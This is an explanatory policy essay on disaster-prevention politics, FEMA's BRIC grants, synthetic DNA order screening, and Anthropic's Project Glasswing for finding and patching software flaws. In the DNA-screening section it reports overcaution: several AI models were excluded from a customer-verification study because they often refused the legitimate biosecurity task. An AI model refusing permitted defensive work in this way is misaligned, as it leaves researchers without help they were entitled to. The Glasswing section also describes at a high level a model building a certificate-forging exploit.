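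The effect seems to wear off. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put hurricane protection first. The questions differed slightly, which explains some of the drop but surely not all of it. Work begun after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had also lost its urgency. The government planned to finish expanding the city's flood defences by 1978, then by 1991, then by 2008, and they were still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

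### Surveys that point the other way

Votes are indirect evidence of what people want. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans directly, surveying 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. The responses differed from what Healy and Malhotra's work would suggest. A survey company recruited respondents to fill quotas instead of drawing them at random, so the samples may differ from the population in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

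Respondents read an explanation of prevention and relief and a warning that more spending might mean higher taxes, then chose which should come first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief, and the rest answered "other". Strong majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters, Republicans, people with little trust in government and people who saw no need to rely on experts. Asked how much to spend, 29% of respondents wanted "much more" for prevention and 22% wanted that for relief.

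Survey respondents may give whatever answer sounds responsible, and Gilens and colleagues tried several ways of ruling this out. Before the questionnaire mentioned prevention or relief, respondents wrote down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. Later they read nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had so far read only the case for it, and 0.72 among those who had read both cases. The corresponding averages for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Counterarguments reduced support for both by similar amounts, and prevention stayed ahead.

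The researchers also described a governor running for re-election who had either increased spending on prevention or relief, or declined to. They told respondents that higher taxes and cuts to other programmes had funded any increase. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention spending and by 1.5 points with relief spending.

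A search of a national database for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters found twelve. Eleven of these were referendums that a legislature had put on a general election ballot. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums from 1990 to 2016. At that rate about eight would have passed, so preparedness measures did roughly as well as referendums in general. Some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, when the measures were most likely to pass, though legislators probably also time other referendums for when they are likely to pass. Only one of the twelve, California's 2006 flood bond, had a statewide poll to compare with the result. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion supported it in the poll, and it won 64% of the vote.

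In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans in an online survey to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino took this to mean that the public wants to spend slightly less than half on preparedness, and they looked for the causes of opposition. Gilens and colleagues interpreted the same figure as mass support, because actual policy gives preparedness a much smaller share. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal spending on relief from 1985 to 2010 was about thirty times spending on preparedness, which received about 3% of the total.

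The gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss. But the survey answer is weak evidence of how strongly people feel, because somebody who had never thought about the subject might split any budget in half. More than 30% of respondents to the same survey also opposed, or were indifferent to, a $2 million dam on a river that floods once every ten years, even though the dam would save about $20 million in a flood. People who had lived through a disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. Patient people were slightly more willing, so shortsightedness may play some part.

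Information about the benefits of preparedness also had a modest effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents, chosen at random, that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave preparedness about $49 million of the $100 million on average, compared with $44 million among the others.

Politicians may not know about public support for preparedness. In a 2022 study, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that state legislators believe their voters care more about relief than preparedness, and that legislators are more willing to spend on relief. The 2035 Initiative, which summarises the study, concludes that legislators are misreading their voters. In the public survey behind this conclusion, described by Gilens and colleagues, respondents learned how much their state spent on preparedness and on relief, what the average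 state spent, and how much damage past disasters had done. On average, they wanted about six times as much spending on each. Because the proportional increase was about the same for both, this result shows support for more disaster spending in general, not a preference for preparedness over relief.

### How both findings can be true

Voters who want more levees may not reward a president who funds one. They would have to hear about the money, connect it with the president, and give it some weight alongside the economy and other election issues. The first two steps are almost automatic with disaster relief, since a farmer who receives a payment after a crop failure knows it came from the government. A flood-control grant goes to local engineers and may never make the news.

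Gilens and colleagues told their survey respondents what the governor had spent and how, while the voters in Healy and Malhotra's election records had to find out for themselves. If most voters never learn who provided prevention, we would expect a majority to support it in a survey but voters not to reward it in an election.

A FEMA programme from the late 1990s offers some support for this. Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders, which made the work more visible than an ordinary grant. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat the result as only suggestive, because FEMA had picked the communities and they could not rule out other differences. The next administration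 cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

News coverage can also influence officials directly. In one experiment that Gilens and colleagues cite, researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

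Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. Large projects should be easier to notice than small ones, yet Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward the large ones either. Survey respondents judging an imaginary governor also have only one or two facts to consider, while real voters have hundreds. Gilens and colleagues suggest that surveys count everyone equally, while politicians hear most from people who have just lost their homes. A large majority with a mild preference for prevention may carry less weight than a small group that urgently needs relief.

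In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short argues that officials should feel emboldened to invest more in prevention, and that those who expect voters to punish them or give them no reward are wrong. The fear of punishment does look misplaced, since election records show no significant loss of votes from preparedness spending. Short says a backlash is unlikely if a project has support from both parties, avoids waste, and comes with an explanation of why it is needed. But the evidence that voters will reward officials is limited to a hypothetical governor and one unproven comparison.

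### BRIC, from application to payment

Public support has not been enough to sustain funding for the main American preparedness programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC). BRIC was the country's largest source of competitive grants for work done before disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). A 2018 law, which President Trump signed in his first term, set money aside for it within the government's Disaster Relief Fund. FEMA began awarding grants for fiscal year 2020, and the 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion over five years. A standing share of the relief fund should help a cause that wins few votes, because Congress does not have to choose it repeatedly over something more popular.

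Local governments apply through their states. FEMA selects projects, then reviews each one before it obligates (legally commits) the money. The next table shows four years of applications at each of these stages.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Selected by FEMA | Obligated by late March 2026 | Obligated share of selected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million | 51% |
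| 2021 | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million | 37% |
| 2022 | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million | 16% |
| 2023 | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million | 4% |
| All four | $15.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 22% |

Applicants requested more than three times the available funding, so there was no shortage of projects. Some of that demand arose because towns are more likely to request a flood wall when the federal government will pay for most of it. Even so, the selected projects had been chosen over many others, and more than three quarters of their funding was still uncommitted in 2026.

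Part of the delay came before any political decision. *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 report on BRIC by the Government Accountability Office. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 local grants worth about $2.5 billion, and review typically took seven to nine months. Another 700 applications for about $2.2 billion were still in the second stage of review. FEMA had reimbursed communities only $62 million and closed out 37 grants.

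The $2.5 billion is much larger than the $1.0 billion in the table, but the numbers of projects almost match. The Congressional Research Service counts 1,242 applications with at least some money obligated. Both sources probably describe the same projects, with the larger sum being their full value and the smaller one what FEMA has committed so far. FEMA funds some projects in phases, which would produce such a difference. In either case, the $62 million paid out was little more than 1% of the $4.6 billion that FEMA had selected, so judging American preparedness by announced grants would have greatly overestimated it.

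In January 2025 FEMA invited applications for another $750 million from BRIC, and in February it withdrew the invitation. On 4 April it announced that it was ending the programme, which it called "wasteful and ineffective", according to Aoun Angueira. Later that month it said that it would cancel all projects from the four years that had not yet received their money, and end fully funded projects that had not started construction. This halted about $3.6 billion of work, and lawmakers from both parties objected.

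Twenty states sued in July 2025 to stop FEMA from ending BRIC, its mitigation grant programme. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended the programme, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, barred the government from using BRIC's money for anything else while the case went on. On 11 December he ruled that the government had ended the programme unlawfully, and permanently barred it from doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling does not compel FEMA to award any particular grant, and FEMA may still replace BRIC with a different mitigation programme.

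FEMA promised to comply but gave no timetable, so in February 2026 the states went back to court. On 6 March the judge gave the agency 14 days to report the status of every BRIC project in the states that had sued, and 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA published the invitation on 25 March. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it had awarded no BRIC grants and obligated no BRIC money, according to Bureaucracy Times.

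The effects of the interruption go beyond the missing year. A flood wall for Aberdeen, in Washington state, fell behind schedule, according to the local congressman. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reported in June that communities elsewhere were scrambling to scale back infrastructure projects they had planned for years. Towns that have spent years preparing an application may also hesitate to start another. None of the five mechanisms accounts for this, because they concern voters. BRIC fits better with another reason that Gilens and colleagues mention, the limits of institutions. An agency can be slow to turn an appropriation into a flood wall, and new leadership can try to stop the work altogether.

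### What has happened since the reopening

The new round offers $1 billion for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined. FEMA offered the same amount for 2023 alone and $2.3 billion for 2022. No applicant may receive more than 15% of the total, according to a May bulletin from FEMA (2026). Applications closed on 23 July.

Under its new rules, BRIC no longer pays for planning or provides direct technical assistance, and it favours big infrastructure projects that are ready to start. Aoun Angueira points out that this may put small communities at a disadvantage, because they often lack the staff to prepare a project. First-time applicants and poor communities do get some extra points in the scoring. One of the five questions set out earlier was whether recipients can put the money to use, and the new rules probably make that harder for the places with the fewest engineers.

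There seems to be no public list of projects chosen from the $1 billion. If reviews still take seven to nine months, the first awards would not be due until early 2027, so the lack of awards by December 2026 doesn't show that FEMA is withholding the money. In September, FEMA announced more than $17 million for protection against future disasters in six states (Coppernoll, 2026, *FEMA to allocate more than $17 million in grant funding*). That is less than 2% of the new round, and it is unclear whether the money comes from BRIC.

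Other federal preparedness funding has run into similar trouble. After a major disaster, a state can normally ask for extra funds to reduce the damage from the next one. By March 2026, President Trump had not approved any such request for a year, according to Aoun Angueira. In July, 25 states sued over hundreds of millions of dollars in preparedness and homeland security grants. They accuse the administration of withholding the money to make them change their policies on elections and immigration, according to CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*.

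## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Flood walls depend on money that Congress has to approve and FEMA has to release. Screening DNA orders requires far less federal money because the companies that make the DNA do the checking, but the practice has spread slowly.

Biologists routinely buy DNA online. The customer sends a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the supplier makes and ships the molecule. Developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests depend on this service, but a malicious customer could use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. When scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, the material cost more than $10 per nucleotide (one letter of the sequence). The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

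Screening is a form of defensive hardening that its promoters advocate with AI in mind. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the American think tank IFP, is based on the expectation that AI will let many more people carry out advanced biological work years before vaccines and protective equipment could reach everyone. The charity Sentinel Bio, which presents the strategy as its own in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), had compared DNA with more than 200 other points where a defender might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and none looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus needs synthetic DNA, and each order shows what the customer wants and who they are.

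### From order to shipment

The supplier's software compares each ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and flags any match as a "sequence of concern". The supplier also checks the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of this check. When somebody opens an account, staff look for the name on watchlists, confirm the person's employer and email address, and ask what the research is for. If the software later flags an order, a specialist searches for publications or patents that would explain it, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. The supplier then ships the order, refuses it, or asks for more documents.

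Flagged orders seldom indicate bad intent, because people who develop a vaccine against a dangerous virus often need parts of that virus. The specialist therefore spends time mostly on legitimate customers, and that time is the expensive part of screening. Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates that, averaged over all gene-length orders, checking the sequence costs £0.10 and checking the customer costs £0.95. For an order that the software flags, the costs are £0.53 and £73. The two figures for checking customers imply that the software flags at most about one order in 77.

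Other estimates of the cost of a false alarm vary widely. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 per flagged order but notes that some companies report $20. None of these figures includes the time a researcher loses waiting for the DNA.

AI could make the customer check much cheaper. Acelas and colleagues paired each of 41 real researchers with an invented order for a sequence of concern, then had both AI models and people gather the information a specialist would need. Doing this by hand took 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer. Using the best model, with a person reviewing its report, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. The model flagged the right cases 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for people.

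The saving is probably real, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The human screeners were two of the paper's co-authors, who had no training for the task, and one author works for a company that sells screening software. The cost figures exclude any correspondence with the customer. In a separate small test, a fabricated customer deceived eight of the ten AI set-ups on one point. The researchers also had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, so in this case a control on AI capabilities hindered a defence.

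### What screening does to a supplier's profit

Suppose a supplier sells 10,000 genes a year at £60 each and makes £3 on each one before screening. These figures are invented, but the screening costs in the table are the British averages. The AI row assumes that AI cuts the cost of the customer check by the same proportion as in the experiment, which is the best case. The last two rows assume that competition has halved the price, the supplier's other costs and the profit per order.

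| Supplier | Price per order | Screening cost per order | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not screen | £60 | none | £30,000 |
| Screens by hand | £60 | £1.05 | £19,500 |
| Screens with AI help | £60 | £0.18 | £28,200 |
| Does not screen, after prices halve | £30 | none | £15,000 |
| Screens by hand, after prices halve | £30 | £1.05 | £4,500 |

Screening by hand costs less than 2% of the original price but takes more than a third of the profit. A rival that doesn't screen could charge £1 less and still earn slightly more than the supplier that does. Screening takes such a large share of the profit because the margin is thin. At £12 profit per order, it would take only about 9%.

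*Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* reported in 2017 that the cost of screening had stayed roughly constant while DNA got cheaper, so screening took a growing share of a supplier's total costs. Most of the screening cost came from ambiguous orders, which a highly trained person has to review.

Screening reduces a supplier's profit, and because the resulting safety is a public good, the supplier gains almost nothing that its rivals don't also get. Without good records, it is also hard to trace misused DNA to the company that made it, so a careless supplier has little reason to fear blame. There is some commercial pressure to screen, however. IFP's strategy mentions a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

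### How many suppliers screen

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of orders that suppliers screen. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader count of more than 700 suppliers and finds that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some companies may screen without announcing it, so the true fraction may be higher. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. The share of orders screened is therefore probably higher than the share of companies that screen.

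Companies that screen orders may not screen them well. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

IFP argues that screening can work even if some suppliers don't do it, because an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order and may give up. IFP therefore disputes that screening is a weakest-link good, where one careless supplier undoes the work of all the others. With the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, it modelled an attacker facing different levels of coverage. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP's target for 2030 is more than 80%.

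IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison supports deterrence in general, but car thieves steal repeatedly and are likely to be caught eventually, whereas a biological attacker might need to succeed only once. The exact threshold also deserves little weight because it comes from a model of behaviour that nobody has observed. But the model does explain why voluntary screening by a few responsible companies could continue for two decades and still provide little protection.

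### Rules tied to American research grants

Screening in the United States was voluntary at first. In the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software for suppliers, and in 2010 the government published its first guidance (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol.

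In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for stronger screening. It led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The government told researchers with federal life science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, but did not regulate suppliers directly. The first stage was due on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

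President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due, he signed his own order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. The order also asked them to consider research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also supported screening.

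The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the terms:

- Recipients of federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
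- Those suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full only from October 2027. It clearly improves on 2024 because NIST will test the software and the suppliers instead of relying on companies' assurances. But it covers only part of the market. According to Mehta and Hopkins, American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Even if federal grants paid for three quarters of those purchases, the policy would directly cover only 23–30% of the world total. Suppliers with both federally funded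 and other customers may decide to screen everyone, though they don't have to.

RAND's study estimates a net benefit to the EU of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion from a condition on research grants, and about €4.6 billion from a law that covers every supplier. By these estimates, a grant condition like the American one would achieve about a quarter of the benefit of a general law.

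### Bills, guidance and proposals

Several American bills would go further. A 2025 House bill on DNA screening standards had sponsors from both parties. In January 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. A bipartisan House bill followed. Neither of these last two bills has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill, with binding rules from the Commerce Department, for the next Congress to pass early in its term.

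ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) explains that a law would be worth passing even if it only repeated the executive rules, because suppliers are more likely to invest in screening if they expect the requirement to survive a change of president. What happened to the 2024 framework supports this.

Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The guidance was still voluntary in February 2026, when the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that officials were monitoring how many companies followed it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

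The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act of December 2025. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. A bill in New Zealand would also require screening, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium.

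As of December 2026, no country requires all its suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The strongest rule is the US condition on grants, and its requirements are still being phased in.

### Who pays

Suppliers pay for their own checks and recover what they can from customers. IFP points to free software tools, some funded by charities, and concludes that no supplier can now credibly call sequence screening too expensive. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also finds that the tools are fairly cheap and that human review costs more.

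The charitable effort behind screening is tiny. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and wants five times as many. If each cost $250,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the whole field would cost less than $12.5 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than ten times that amount to biosecurity in total by September 2026.

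The public share is harder to pin down because there seems to be no published figure for NIST's screening budget. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both software and suppliers, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by the journal *Science*, the government has not given NIST enough money for this work. The article also cites a warning from Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time with no certainty of funding. Without the money, certification could fall behind the 2027 deadline, because suppliers have to wait for NIST to verify software before they can use it.

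Enforcement costs the government little because it relies on grants that agencies already make. Much of the work falls to universities, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to add heavily to their biosafety officers' workload. The government's budget does not include this cost or the suppliers' costs.

### Why wide support has not produced a law

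On 3 June 2026 an open letter called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank on the political right, helped organise the letter. ARI, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, also wants legislation.

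Many of these supporters give up little by backing a screening rule. A rule for DNA suppliers places no duty on AI companies and might ease the pressure for rules on their models. Suppliers that already screen would gain, because their rivals would have to pay for screening too. This doesn't make the support insincere, but it does mean that few of the signatories lose anything when a bill waits another year, and a senator who lets it wait will probably hear no complaints from voters.

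There has also been no disaster to prompt action. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and gives this as one reason suppliers consider the risk small. Legislators may well think the same.

Other delays have nothing to do with DNA. Mehta and Hopkins write that Congress passes very few laws and that disputes over jurisdiction endanger even bipartisan bills. They also mention staff and budget cuts that have stalled the health department's biosecurity work. Governments in Europe and New Zealand put screening into large biotechnology bills, so it advances only as fast as the most disputed clause. With fewer than 50 full-time specialists, few people are available to draft texts and answer legislators' questions.

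### Objections and replies

Scientists could lose more from screening than suppliers do. RAND counts legitimate research that is delayed, changed, abandoned or moved abroad as a cost. It estimates that a general EU law would bring €6 of benefit for each €1 of cost and a net benefit of €4.6 billion a year, which implies costs of around €900 million a year. For Britain, IFP cites a return of £3.50 for each £1 and a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The EU's implied costs are more than ten times Britain's, but its economy is only five or six times as large, so the two studies must differ in what they count or assume.

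RAND replies that its cost estimates are deliberately high, that DNA is a small part of research budgets, and that far more research would have to leave Europe than it expects before the policy did net harm. The benefits are much less certain than the costs, because they consist mostly of avoiding rare catastrophes, and nobody can measure how often these would have happened. RAND also received part of its funding from Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening. The case for a law holds even if these numbers are far off, but the ratios of 3.5 and 6 are not precise enough to rank screening against other defences.

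The burden would also be uneven. Acelas and colleagues point out that checks relying on public records are faster for well-known professors than for students, new companies or scientists in poorer countries. Large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a law might protect them from competition. AEI finds this argument unpersuasive because the market is fragmented and cheap tools exist. That reply is stronger for sequence checks than for customer checks, for which small suppliers still need skilled staff.

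Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary, but notes that the American policy does not apply abroad and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too. On the policy's reach abroad, Mehta and Hopkins respond that a law covering every sale to American customers, including sales by foreign suppliers, could plausibly affect about half of the world's orders. IFP's model begins to show large benefits near that level, although it uses the share of suppliers rather than orders.

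Benchtop synthesisers are harder to cover because they let a laboratory make its own DNA, leaving no order for a supplier to check. The new American policy requires machines bought with federal funds to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It doesn't apply to machines already in laboratories, though the government encourages manufacturers to offer buy-backs or exchanges. The machines don't yet replace suppliers, because good-quality gene-length DNA is still hard to produce outside a specialist company. Few companies make them, so regulating those companies is feasible in principle, but by IFP's count nobody in the world works full-time on securing the machines.

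## Finding and patching software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview

In both DNA screening and software repair, software handles the cheap work and leaves the expensive work to skilled people. In 2026, AI models made this imbalance much worse by finding flaws faster than people could fix them.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software and the free software that others rely on. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many widely used free programs. About 50 organisations had access at first, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

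Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a capability control that gave defenders time to harden their software. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon build one as capable. Holding the model back could therefore only delay the danger, and the value of the delay depended on how much defenders repaired in the meantime.

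### From a flaw to a protected user

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, open-source software that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The model also wrote a working attack that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake banking site would look genuine. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and many of the people who maintain it are volunteers.

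A flaw in open-source software goes through six steps before a user is safe from it.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a possible flaw | An AI model that Anthropic or a partner runs | Anthropic, and partners beyond their free usage |
| Triage: reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix | One of six outside security firms, or Anthropic | Anthropic |
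| Disclosure: report the flaw privately to the maintainers | The security firm or Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Patch: design, write and test a fix | The maintainers | The maintainers, through unpaid time, or an employer or grant |
| Release: publish the fixed version and usually a warning | The maintainers | The same |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software, such as a hospital or a device maker | Each user |

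By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The delay gives maintainers time to write a patch and users time to install it, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report.

A patch is close to a best-shot good, because one competent repair can protect everybody who runs the program. People tend to undersupply such goods. But each user has to install the patch, and gets most of the benefit of doing so. Anthropic (2026) notes on the public dashboard where it tracks its reports that users may not have installed the patches it counts, so its figures don't measure how many users are protected.

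### What maintainers had fixed by November

By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

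Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic had to use Claude to look for those fixes. Maintainers were also already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

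The dashboard has since become the best source for the totals. Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, reproduced the dashboard's figures for 22 May. The latest count is from 2 November.

| All grades of severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
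| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

These totals include minor flaws, so the 629 patches should be compared with the earlier 97, not with the 75 for serious flaws. The patched share doubled in just over five months, which supports Anthropic's first reason. But over that period maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week, so the number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these need no patch because they are duplicates or the affected code is rarely used. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports.

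Possible flaws also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Another 3,225 reports had gone directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity and that human review is the step that limits the rate.

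Companies have patched their own products much faster. According to Anthropic, its partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale. That is more than three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November, though some of the 2,100 may have been trivial. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Firefox is also open-source, but Mozilla employs engineers who know the code.

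### Outside checks on the numbers

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without giving details.

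The age of the reports and the maintainers' overload explain much of the patch rate that puzzled Schneier. The lack of detail is harder to judge. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so some secrecy is normal. Anthropic posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, outsiders can check that it has not altered them. Until then, the fingerprint proves only that Anthropic had written something down, not that the flaw was real or serious.

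The most detailed outside review is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. It counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of these flaws. It also counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September, and called this a staggering failure.

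The ledger's count of 217 is almost certainly too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 217 includes only findings marked "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's count rose by 208 between early September and early November, so the ledger's increase of 15 probably reflects how Anthropic updates it. VulnCheck's count of 442 credited flaws also suggests that 217 misses many. But outsiders can't verify the 629 either, because most of those flaws are not yet public.

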